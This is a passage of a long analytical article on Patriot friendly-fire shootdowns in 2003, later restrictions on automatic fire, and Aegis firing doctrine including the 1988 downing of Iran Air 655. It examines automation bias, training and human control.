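The evidence for the fault was indirect. Ground crew had checked the Mode 4 system before engine start and found it working, and an RAF air defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported nothing wrong. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any challenge during the mission. It ruled out external damage and a mistake by the navigator, and concluded that a power failure was the most likely explanation. Some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit, so the crew would not have known to use the procedures for flying without IFF. The battery's lack of Mode 1 codes would have made a difference only if the Tornado's Mode 1 was still working after the fault. The ground check had not covered that mode.

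The Defense Science Board found that the problem went well beyond one transponder. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a repair. If so, Central Command's explanation was true but incomplete. An air defence system that depends on coded replies has to allow for missing ones, especially when exercises have already shown that they are common.

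The inquiries also disagreed about how much to blame the operators. In the Tornado case, Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew. In the F/A-18 case, it found that soldiers had violated launch procedures but announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. The Army's board of inquiry, whose reports remained classified, severely criticised the institution. In extracts that Hawley published, the board wrote that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". It objected to training that relied on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement.

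According to Hawley, an Army board also recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that he had enough evidence after launch to stop the engagement. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. The timing supports him, since White's father said the missiles hit less than 10 seconds after his son reported seeing them launch. In that time the director would have had to doubt a threat that two batteries and his own post had confirmed, and then order the missiles destroyed. The procedural violations are a better basis for criticism because they came before the launch, but an officer who did not realise that "ready" meant "fire" had little reason to think that following procedure mattered so much.

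In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory how crews had come to show what he called an "absolute trust in automation". The team read the board reports, interviewed staff and watched crews train. It concluded that designers had automated tasks without working out what was left for operators to do, and that the Army's training and staffing after the 1991 war had made matters worse. The operators had mostly done what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley was not a neutral judge, since he had warned about much of this a decade earlier, but the Defense Science Board, which had finished its work by June 2004, separately reached a similar diagnosis.

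| Inquiry | Main explanation | View of the operators |
|---|---|---|
| US Central Command, Tornado | The aircraft's IFF failed | Fired in perceived self-defence; no negligence |
| US Central Command, F/A-18 | Two batteries and the command post took the jet for a missile | Violated launch procedures; no discipline |
| RAF board of inquiry | Eight factors, five of them concerning Patriot | Fully trained and within the rules, but not prepared for false alarms |
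| Army board | Training too limited for so lethal a system | Reprimand proposed for the tactical director |
| Defense Science Board | Poor IFF, weak links between sensors, largely automatic operation | Taught to trust the software |
| Army Research Laboratory | Years of decisions on design, training and staffing | Did what they had learned to do |

The inquiries also led to different ideas about human control. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to be more involved in running the battery. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more control without adding much time. In the same article, Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned against changes that would slow future operations and argued that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. The war record gives his argument some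 support, as Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage or casualties.

CNA doubts that the moment of launch should be the focus. A person decided to fire at White, and the decision was a bad one, but CNA points to choices that others had made hours or days before: nobody set up safe corridors for returning aircraft or made sure that Patriot and the radar aircraft shared the same air picture, and training did not stress checking tracks against outside information. The RAF board had reached a similar conclusion about the Tornado, whose crew kept to the published speed and height on a route that took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.

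The two shootdowns partly support both positions. Better corridors or data links might have saved both aircraft without any change in how Patriot fired. But the battery that spared White's wingman had no corridor and no better link. Its officers had enough time to look. Console checks need that time, so they are least reliable for batteries close to the front.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights

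In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, which helps explain why trained crews with a mostly accurate system shot down two friendly aircraft.

When real targets are this rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms relative to true ones. Suppose the software detected all nine missiles and also raised a false missile alarm on one friendly sortie in 10,000. That would make it right about 99.99 percent of friendly flights. The share of alarms that are false is:

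false alarms ÷ (false alarms + real missiles)

If one in 10,000 of the 41,000 sorties triggered a false alarm, there would be 4.1 false alarms. Adding the nine real missiles gives 13.1 alarms, so a crew that saw a missile symbol would be looking at a friendly aircraft 31 percent of the time. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the reliability of an alarm depends on how common real missiles are as well as on the accuracy of the detector.

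| One false alarm in every | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sorties | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 10,000 sorties | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 20,500 sorties | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 41,000 sorties | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 450,000 sorties | 0.09 | 9 | 1% |

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. In this model, that corresponds to one false alarm in 20,500 sorties. This rate is somewhat lower than the example rate of one in 10,000, but two events are too few to tell the rates apart. At the example rate, about 22 percent of such wars would still have two or fewer false alarms by chance.

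The same software's alarms would be much more reliable in the kind of war the Army had trained its crews for. With nine enemy missiles and only 900 friendly sorties, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 0.09 false alarms, and about 99 percent of alarms would be real, so crews could reasonably trust the display. In Iraq they still trusted it, although many more friendly aircraft were flying nearby.

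This model counts each sortie as one chance of error, although an aircraft might pass several radars, each of which updates its track many times. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The model also includes many flights that never came within Patriot's range, and it counts only the nine real missiles that Patriot engaged. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported six others that batteries let pass because of where they were going to land. If crews saw all 15 on their screens, the false share in the one-in-10,000 example drops to 21 percent.

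The comparison with two in 11 also confuses alarms with shots. Crews ignored or rejected many false alarms, so only some of them led to engagements. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment. If there were just 200, against 15 real missiles, 93 percent of missile symbols would have been false. On these figures, crews screened out nearly all the errors, and the order of 2 April to bring the launchers to ready bypassed that screening for a few seconds.

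The F/A-18 shootdown fits the model poorly if Hawley is right about the interference. In that case the computer reported a missile where there was nothing, rather than mistaking White's jet for one, and the interceptor's seeker then locked onto the jet. The number of such errors would depend on how closely commanders had placed the radars as well as on how many friendly aircraft were flying, and the errors would come in clusters, like the 15 tracks that appeared together on 3 April. Spacing out the batteries or changing their radar settings might then have helped more than improving the classification of aircraft.

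The Tornado is a different exception, because the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile and Iraq fired none. Every alarm for that type of missile was therefore false, however accurate the software was. Commanders could not have been certain of this in advance, but they could have known, as the RAF board pointed out, which threats Iraq posed, and could have narrowed the criteria before the war began.

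## Patriot after 2003: which restrictions lasted

After the F/A-18 shootdown, commanders in Iraq issued orders limiting what Patriot could do automatically, before the inquiries were complete. Over the next 15 years the Army also increased oversight of crews, introduced new software, improved IFF and changed training. The strictest order, which took the decision to fire away from the batteries, was still largely in force in 2017.

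### Authority moves to the Air Force

The Air Force has operational control of Patriot units. After the second shootdown, Hawley writes, the Air Force withdrew all engagement authority from the batteries, even in self-defence. A crew could fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority approved that particular shot. Soldiers could no longer fire solely because they believed an anti-radiation missile was coming, as a battery had when it killed the Tornado's crew. The order also set aside the Air Force's own principle that rules of engagement always include a right of self-defence.

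The order slowed Patriot crews down. A crew that detects a ballistic missile late may need every remaining second to verify it and launch, which leaves no time to ask another service for permission. Hawley judged that the order effectively "took Patriot out of the fight".

The order let no missiles through in 2003, because Iraq gave Patriot no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. The batteries did not launch again in the war, so the order's effect on safety is also untested. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force kept authority over every Patriot shot. The Army's 2020 doctrine favours leaving the decision to fire to the lowest practical level, but a commander can accept that principle and still reserve the decision in a particular theatre.

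Commanders may also have barred crews from setting launchers to fully automatic, according to an article on the website Trench Art. The article gives no end date for the ban. Hawley does not mention a separate ban, so the article may be describing the launcher-standby measure. The restriction did not become a lasting principle. By 2017 Hawley was arguing that defending against a saturation attack requires a high level of automation, and he warned that crews could also err by trusting the computer too little and holding it back.

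Trench Art also reports an order for pilots to use unencrypted IFF because it was more reliable than encrypted IFF. Under the 1987 rules, even an unencrypted reply was enough to prevent automatic fire, but an enemy can imitate such a reply more easily than an encrypted one.

### A bigger command post and new software

In 2003 two people in a van made the final check on a shot. The Army planned to replace them with a Fire Coordination Center, a larger team in the battalion command post modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Hawley explained in 2007 that this team would become the "trigger-puller" if the Army could show that the team understood the air picture better and still decided in time.

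Involving more people can bring in more information, but the F/A-18 case is a reason for caution, because the battalion command post gave the order that released the interceptors. In 2017 Hawley confirmed that the Army had added oversight to the chain of command, but he did not say whether the Center had taken over the decision to fire.

The Army tested the Center together with Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a software release meant to correct many of the faults exposed in Iraq. Hawley's team evaluated the soldiers' performance. Fratricides were again "all-too-frequent", and so were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections.

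The test is weaker evidence against the software than it first appears. When it began, the soldiers had completed their training events without reaching the performance goals, and testers rewrote parts of the test to work around the soldiers' weaknesses. Hawley points out that such a test cannot separate the system's faults from the crew's. He also describes enormous pressure to support the release on a promise of later fixes. The request for approval mostly left out the problems with training and human performance.

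The Pentagon's test office went on to find much the same weakness in each later release:

| Release | Operational test | Finding about the crews |
|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | About 2006 | Some tasks needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided |
| PDB-6.5 | November 2009 to July 2010 | The system had become too complex for operators' abilities and training |
| PDB-7 | Planned to start in mid-2011 | Training inadequate for complex engagements |
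| PDB-8 | October 2016 to November 2017 | Training still inadequate, with new problems in how soldiers and equipment worked together |

DOT&E also found that PDB-6 had increased the workload of some operators. The equipment did improve. Patriot hit all five targets in the PDB-8 flight tests, and PDB-8 included measures against false tracks and better Mode 5 IFF, the replacement for the Mode 4 equipment that had performed so badly in Iraq. But even with a perfect IFF mode, the crew must still judge whether an aircraft with a failed transponder is hostile, and hitting a target known to be hostile does not test that judgement.

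In 2010 DOT&E said its recommendations to test Patriot in joint and coalition exercises and to flight-test it against an anti-radiation missile target were unfinished. It still recommended both in its report for 2017, and wanted the exercises to include many types of aircraft, sensor and weapon. These gaps in testing matter because the two main factors in the Tornado shootdown were crowded allied airspace and Patriot mistaking the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

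### Teaching crews to doubt the screen

According to Hawley, the most important change after 2003 was that the Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. Instructors added incidents like those in Iraq to the course and taught trainees how to query the computer's classification and identification of a track, the check that spared White's wingman.

In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that for 12 years the officers who control engagements had trained mainly on ballistic missiles, and that their skill at following all other traffic had atrophied. Yet Hawley found in 2017 that training had hardly grown longer. Most of the new material had been added to old courses, and soldiers still left the consoles before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred during tests of later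 software, especially when events departed from the script. The Defense Science Board had asked for practice with such "unbriefed surprises".

One reason is how the Army handles test results. When a test exposes faulty equipment, the programme manager has to submit a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator follows its progress. For the failings of PDB-6 training, the evaluator concluded that he had no authority to demand a plan from the commands responsible for schools and units. Unlike software faults, training faults therefore had no deadline and no one responsible for fixing them. Fixing the training would also have required the Army to keep soldiers in the same job for longer than it normally did.

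### Connecting the batteries

The Defense Science Board described a Patriot battery in 2003 as often "very much alone". It expected MEADS, a new air defence system developed with European firms, to ease this problem and replace Patriot by about 2015. MEADS did not replace Patriot on schedule, and in 2018 the Army was still preparing to field new Patriot software.

The Army's other answer is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which joins radars and launchers from different units in one network. Hawley listed a planned system of this kind among the improvements that would follow from his team's work. With IBCS, a crew like the one that shot down the Tornado does not have to rely on its own radar and a radio relay. But shared data helps only when another sensor has a better view. The batteries near Karbala all showed the same false missile, and a faster network would have spread that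 error sooner.

There is little public evidence on how IBCS crews divide the work with the computer. In 2017 Hawley saw the programmes for Patriot's successors in general as repeating an old pattern, in which the Army sets requirements first and learns how well soldiers cope with the system only when the design is nearly finished.

### Ukraine: automatic fire against ballistic missiles

Ukraine received its first Patriot battery in spring 2023 and soon faced the kind of saturation attack that automatic mode was designed to handle. According to the brigade commander quoted in Babel's *The commander of the anti-aircraft brigade told how on May 16 Patriot*, 16 ballistic targets arrived from different directions almost at once in the early hours of 16 May, most of them aimed at the Patriot.

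Ukrinform's *Patriot system cannot be destroyed by Kinzhal single missile* (2023) quotes Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, as saying afterwards that automatic mode lets Patriot shoot down targets "without human intervention, as it did last night". The statement is unusually direct about a weapon's mode in a particular battle, but Ihnat made it on television, and Ukraine has not published the engagement logs. In October 2025 he described the practice as routine. Tyshchenko (2025), in *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective*, quotes him as saying that Patriot works in automatic mode when it engages ballistic missiles.

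An operator in the same brigade describes a slightly different division of labour. In hromadske's *10 seconds to destroy a missile*, he says his team has at most ten seconds to find and engage a missile, that "sometimes we launch as soon as the system locks on", and that this leaves perhaps one second to think. He may mean that he presses the button himself, but one second would still be too short to check a track against anything else.

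The first crews had little time to prepare. They trained for ten weeks in Oklahoma and two more in Poland, and were in combat within days, Santora reported in the New York Times. When the first battery shot down a Kinzhal, a Russian air-launched ballistic missile, its commander did not fully understand what his team had destroyed. Even so, two batteries shot down all 34 ballistic missiles that Russia fired at Kyiv in May and June 2023. This is strong evidence for automatic fire against real missiles, but much weaker evidence about the risk to friendly aircraft, because crews under those attacks seldom had reason to doubt that a missile symbol was a real missile.

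Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles later fell to 37 percent in August 2025 and 6 percent in September, according to Financial Times figures cited by Tyshchenko. Russia had apparently modified its missiles to dive or manoeuvre near the end of their flight. This makes the interception point harder for the computer to calculate, and returning the decision to fire to a person would not have solved that problem.

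A shortage of interceptors has meanwhile restricted Patriot fire in ways that safety orders did not. The operator's unit saves its interceptors, which cost about $3.7 million each, for ballistic missiles and leaves Shahed attack drones to mobile gun teams. *One missile per target* (Konyk, 2026) reports that another Ukrainian unit also fires at cruise missiles but uses one interceptor per target, where American doctrine allows two. These limits last because every wasted shot leaves the crew with one fewer interceptor for the next night.

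### Aircraft lost in Ukraine

On 26 August 2024 a Ukrainian F-16 crashed during a mass missile and drone attack, killing its pilot, Oleksii Mes. The F-16s had arrived only weeks earlier, so Patriot crews had a new kind of friendly aircraft flying among their targets.

Accounts of why Ukraine's F-16 was lost conflict. The Kyiv Independent's *F-16 fighter jet unlikely shot down by friendly fire from Patriot* (2024) cites two senior American officials who thought Patriot was an unlikely culprit, and a Telegraph report that early findings pointed to it. Sources later told The Wall Street Journal that Ukraine's Patriots lacked Link 16, the data network allied forces use to share their air picture, and that this may have led to a mistaken shot, according to The EurAsian Times' *Patriot Missile Shot Down Ukraine’s F-16 Fighter Jet*. 112.ua also listed falling debris from a Russian missile as a possible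 cause and reported that the state inquiry was still waiting for expert examinations.

If a Patriot did fire the shot, the missing network would resemble the weak links that left batteries isolated in 2003. But nobody has published the battery's mode, the label on the track or the name of the headquarters that controlled the battery, so the case is not yet evidence for or against automatic fire.

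A second loss involved a correctly identified enemy aircraft. On 24 January 2024 a Patriot shot down a Russian Il-76 transport near Belgorod. American officials cited by Brovko in *NYT* said that Ukraine did not know the aircraft might be carrying prisoners, as Russia claimed. Russia later returned bodies that it linked to the crash. The Media Initiative for Human Rights' *A year of silence* reports that investigators had DNA matches for more than fifty by January 2025. If the dead were Ukrainian prisoners, Ukraine killed its own soldiers without any fault in the radar or software. A check at the console would not have caught this, because no sensor shows who is on board.

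### The Gulf, 2026

An explosion over the Mahazza district of Bahrain before dawn on 9 March 2026 injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. Apart from the American F-15Es lost over Kuwait, it is the Patriot incident with the best public evidence from the 2026 war with Iran. US Central Command blamed an Iranian drone and called reports of a failed Patriot a lie.

*Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, 2026) traced a video of the launch to a site near Riffa, about seven kilometres from the damage. The site had held a Patriot battery since at least 2009, while Bahrain received its own Patriots only in 2024. The paper concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that the battery was American, and that most of the damage came from its interceptor exploding at low altitude. In response to questions from Reuters, Bahrain's government acknowledged that a Patriot had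 been involved but insisted that the missile had hit a drone in mid-air (Landay, Pell and Hartman, 2026, *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds*).

Neither government produced evidence of a drone. The interceptor flew much lower than the one launched just before it, which could mean that it malfunctioned or that the crew deliberately fired at something low. Lewis and his colleagues said a deliberate shot would have been irresponsible because it put a residential area under the blast. It would also mean that the crew used Patriot against a type of target that Ukrainian operators engage with guns instead.

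None of the restrictions imposed after 2003, including the move of engagement authority up to the Air Force, would prevent a launch caused by a malfunction. In October 2007, a Patriot launched by accident during an exercise in Qatar and destroyed itself over farmland, AFP reported in *Pentagon confirms accidental Patriot launch* (2007). Nobody was hurt, and the Pentagon did not know the cause at the time.

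The published accounts of the Bahrain shot do not establish whether the battery was in automatic mode, what label the target had, who authorised the launch or whether the crew was using IBCS. It is therefore unclear whether the Air Force's control over Patriot shots, the longest-lasting of the 2003 restrictions, remained in force through the first weeks of a war in which Patriot crews again had to stop missiles.

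## Aegis: automatic firing by written rule, and Iran Air Flight 655

The US Navy's Aegis system entered service in 1983, a year before Patriot, and can also fire without a human order for each shot. Its crews keep that ability switched off most of the time. They turn it on through rules they write themselves, which normally only the captain may activate. In the system's worst accident, the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner, people gave the order to fire.

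### Four settings and a set of written rules

Aegis links a warship's radar to its weapons against aircraft, ships and submarines, and more than eighty US warships carry it. Its central computer, Command and Decision, acts on doctrine statements, which are rules that specify what it may do with which tracks. Scharre's *Army of None* gives the best public description of how crews use them. Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and later watched a team at the Navy's Aegis school in Dahlgren, Virginia, fire simulated shots.

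| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do | Time to launch at Dahlgren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Work out how to hit the target, then fire | Under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Does part of the calculation | Finish the preparation, then fire | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Does more of the preparation | Fire | Not reported |
| Auto-Special | Prepares and fires | Nothing, but a person can stop it | A few seconds |

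Despite the names, only Auto-Special is an automatic mode in the sense used for Patriot. A captain can also apply different settings to different threats, for example by requiring a human decision against aircraft while letting Aegis fire by itself at cruise missiles. Hawley had wanted Patriot crews to be able to do much the same.

Other doctrine statements govern the steps before a shot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes rules that send an IFF challenge to every track in a chosen area, assign an identity based on a track's location, speed, course and IFF reply, or delete tracks that look like weather clutter. An identity rule can therefore make an aircraft subject to a firing rule before anyone has looked at it.

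### One rule, two tracks

The Navy does not publish its doctrine statements, so this rule is invented. Suppose a captain worried about sea-skimming missiles lets Aegis fire by itself at any track that meets all five conditions in the table. The first track is an imaginary sea-skimming missile. The second is Iran Air Flight 655, as the cruiser USS Vincennes recorded it shortly before shooting it down.

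| Condition | Sea-skimming missile | Iran Air 655 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 nautical miles | 15 miles: met | 16 miles: met |
| Below 1,000 feet | 50 feet: met | 11,230 feet: not met |
| Faster than 450 knots | 550 knots: met | 371 knots: not met |
| Heading for the ship | Met | Met |
| No reply to IFF | Met | Replied with a civil code: not met |
| Result | Aegis fires | Aegis does not fire |

At 550 knots the missile would reach the ship in 98 seconds. A manual launch could take more than half of that time, leaving little for a second shot if the first one missed. The airliner fails three of the conditions for automatic firing, and failing any one would have been enough to prevent it. The computer applies the conditions in the same way however frightened or busy the crew is, but it cannot detect a badly chosen condition.

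### Who writes the rules and who holds the key

Months before a ship deploys, a board of its officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts the statements, using the expected missions and intelligence on the region, and the captain approves them. The crew groups the statements into packages, some for when there is enough time to study each track and others for a saturation attack. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Dahlgren school when Scharre visited, said he would group the statements for a major war so that one button activated them all.

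Only the captain may activate doctrine, unless the captain's written orders delegate the authority to the tactical action officer on watch. Galluch had 18 years' experience when he took command of the destroyer USS Ramage, whereas the officer who decided to fire at the Tornado in 2003 was a 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training.

When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew tests whether anything in the local traffic would trigger a statement. A hardware lock, the Fire Inhibit Switch, makes this safe because no voltage can reach the launchers unless someone inserts a key and turns it from red to green. At Dahlgren the key stayed on red even after the team had activated Auto-Special. When Galluch ordered it turned to green, a simulated missile launched within seconds, and the tactical action officer immediately turned the key back to red. In another run the team destroyed its own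 missile in flight.

With Auto-Special active, turning the key to green is an order to fire at any track that already qualifies, as bringing the launchers to ready was in the Patriot launch of 2 April 2003. The Aegis team understood this because the same people, in the same room, had activated the rule and were holding the key, whereas in Iraq the command post and the batteries had split those tasks.

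Galluch said he had spent months at a time in the Gulf with no doctrine active, but with his statements tested and ready. He wanted a person in the loop as much as possible and kept Auto-Special for attacks that would overwhelm a watch team of ten or twelve. He was describing good practice as head of the school, and the Navy has not published records of how often ships at sea activate Auto-Special or whether crews leave it on after a raid.

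### The Vincennes, 3 July 1988

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The United States then revised its rules of engagement in the Persian Gulf to make clear that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The revised rules widened the conditions under which people could decide to fire, and shaped what the crew of the Vincennes expected when the ship arrived a year later.

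Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry into the shootdown, published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civil airfield, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats at high speed and opened fire at 06:43 UTC. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late, on a route that led towards the ships.

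The Vincennes's computers recorded the airliner's position, altitude and IFF replies second by second, so Fogarty could compare the data with the crew's testimony, which the investigators of Patriot's failures in 2003 could not do.

| Time (UTC) | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47–06:48 | New track, climbing through 2,500 feet at 44 miles, replying with civil code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
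| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, climbing, civil code only | The identification supervisor reports a military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | The ship tells its commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire; some operators believe the aircraft is descending |
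| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | An operator repeatedly reports falling altitude; the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | Two missiles launch |

The missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship and killed all 290 people on board.

People approved every step. The captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key, and a missile supervisor asked for confirmation of the order before pressing the button that authorised the launch. Even the ship's one working Phalanx gun was set to automatic with a hold-fire order in effect. The Department of Defense left the findings on the ship's active doctrine statements out of the public version of the report.

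Rogers could have fired when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited until it was ten miles away because the ship had picked up no radar signals that would confirm it was a fighter. The aircraft covered those ten miles in about a minute and a half. The Patriot officers tracking the second F/A-18 in Iraq used their extra time to look at the flight data, but nobody advising Rogers on the Vincennes did so, and his information got worse while he waited.

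### The code, the altitude and the silence

The military code probably came from another aircraft. When the airliner took off, the identification supervisor selected it on his console and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his console moved with the airliner, but his separate IFF unit kept accepting replies from a region over Bandar Abbas until someone moved that region by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground there had probably replied. The supervisor attached its reply to the airliner, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens. The main system never recorded that code for the airliner.

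The reports of falling altitude are harder to explain, because the operator who made most of them had a console that showed the altitude rising. Two Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already believe is happening. Fogarty also considered whether the operator had read out the range and been misunderstood, or had confused the range and altitude figures on his display. The range was falling, so anyone who mistook it for altitude would have thought the aircraft was descending.

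The error then spread as several crew members recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The data show that the airliner passed that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and flying at more than 500 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

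The aircraft's silence seemed to confirm that it was hostile. The Vincennes sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the international one. Fogarty thought that the pilots, busy climbing and talking to controllers, were probably not monitoring the international frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The ship also pointed its fire-control radar at the airliner, which would have alarmed a fighter pilot, but airliners normally have no equipment to detect this.

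Recent experience had also led the crew to expect that a challenged aircraft would be military. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But the ships had chosen suspicious tracks to challenge, and more than 1,000 airline flights crossed the region each week.

### Stress, staffing or design?

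Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported, when the inquiry's findings leaked, that Navy officers had feared it would discredit Aegis. Fogarty concluded that the system had worked as designed, and that stress and fixation on the task may have played a major role. The ship was fighting gunboats with one of its two main guns jammed. To aim the other, it turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks in the command centre.

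Staffing had removed one possible check on the reports that the aircraft was diving. Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to a seat beside him, where the officer also had to report by radio to the admiral's staff. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying, took over the old post. The experienced officer passed on the reports of a dive without looking at the readout in front of him. He told the inquiry that he "had no reason to doubt" the sailors who had made them. He trusted those sailors in the way that people with automation bias trust a machine.

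The display design made such a check less likely. The senior officers watched four large screens that could not show altitude in real time, so they had to look down at a small text display for it. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF region follow the selected track. Crowe, who had tried a mock-up of the system, wanted Aegis to separate crucial information from the rest.

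*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, traces flaws like these to procurement, in which contractors write the software and sailors first try it when it is too late to change much. The IFF unit and the screens fit this explanation well. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, goes further and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. That was true of the Vincennes's displays, but Aegis crews rewrite their firing rules before each deployment. Poor design also does not explain everything, since the air defence officer could have read the correct altitude on a screen at a glance.

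The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same airliner. Its captain judged the airliner harmless because it would not pass close to his ship, it was emitting no radar signals, F-14s had limited ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had been harmless. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a pilgrim flight. This suggests that the available evidence could support the right answer, but the comparison is imperfect because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not flying towards it.

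### Would correct information have saved the airliner?

Crowe thought the errors had probably made no difference. He wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated the track as "unidentified assumed hostile" because it had left a shared military airfield during a gun battle, was flying straight at the ship and had not answered radio warnings. He added that an attacker could have used a civil code, and that even an aircraft at 13,000 feet could have attacked within the next nine miles. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, disagreed about the altitude and wrote that the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Fogarty believed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

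Crowe's defence of Captain Rogers is the more troubling view. If Crowe was right, Rogers was in effect applying a rule that treated any unidentified aircraft approaching in silence during a fight as hostile until proved otherwise. Any airliner on that route at that moment would have met its conditions. The rule was much broader than the invented one for missiles, and nobody had tested it against a day's airline traffic.

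Scharre argues that more automation might have helped, since a well-written doctrine statement should not have triggered fire on an aircraft sending a civil code on an airline route. This holds for a rule aimed at missiles, but a rule aimed at fighters would have been harder to write. Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots and Airbuses usually climbed at 350 to 370, so a rule could not have told them apart by speed. Iranian military aircraft had also used civil codes and followed airline routes, so a captain who feared a disguised attack might have left out the code and route conditions that would have protected the airliner.

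The inquiry's account of the fight is also open to dispute. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because its boats had started the clash and its controllers had let an airliner fly into it. Scharre writes that the American ships had chased the boats into Iranian waters, although the Vincennes reported in its radio warnings that it was in international waters. If he is right, the ship's own pursuit caused some of the time pressure that excused the mistake. But he also describes two aircraft taking off close together, one of them an F-14, whereas Fogarty found that the next aircraft left Bandar Abbas about seven minutes after the airliner, roughly as the missiles launched.

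Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement and no punishment. His main proposed safeguard was that airliners cross the Gulf above 25,000 feet, where ships would be unlikely to see them as a threat. This depended on airlines and air traffic authorities rather than on the ships. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air defence officer, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

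### Did training and culture make Aegis safer than Patriot?

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to show how organisations shape automation bias. They regard the two systems' automatic functions as very similar but find that the Army built up trust in the system while the Navy favoured human decisions. They point to the rote drills that the Army's own inquiry criticised and to 2002 Army guidance that made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. They say that in some of the 2003 incidents, a person in semi-automatic mode confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified track. On Aegis ships, several sailors work on identifying each track, and a 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty.

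Hawley, whom Scharre interviewed, supports much of this. He said that Navy leaders were "absolutely paranoid" about another Vincennes and had spent heavily on learning to use Aegis safely. The Army, by contrast, judged commanders on how many trained crews they kept ready, which discouraged demanding tests. Apart from these cultural differences, Hawley said, Aegis crews use their system daily at sea and find out how well they are doing, whereas deployed Patriot crews mostly watch screens that show little activity.

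The dates weaken the comparison, because the 1991 manual and Hawley's and Galluch's remarks all describe the Navy after the Vincennes accident and are weak evidence of the crew's attitudes in 1988. The Navy's caution may be a result of the accident, in which case the paper is largely comparing a service that had already had a disaster with one that had not. The manual also reflects less scepticism than the paper suggests. It told sailors who were short of time and had no correct IFF reply to assume that the contact was an enemy, much as the crew of the Vincennes had done.

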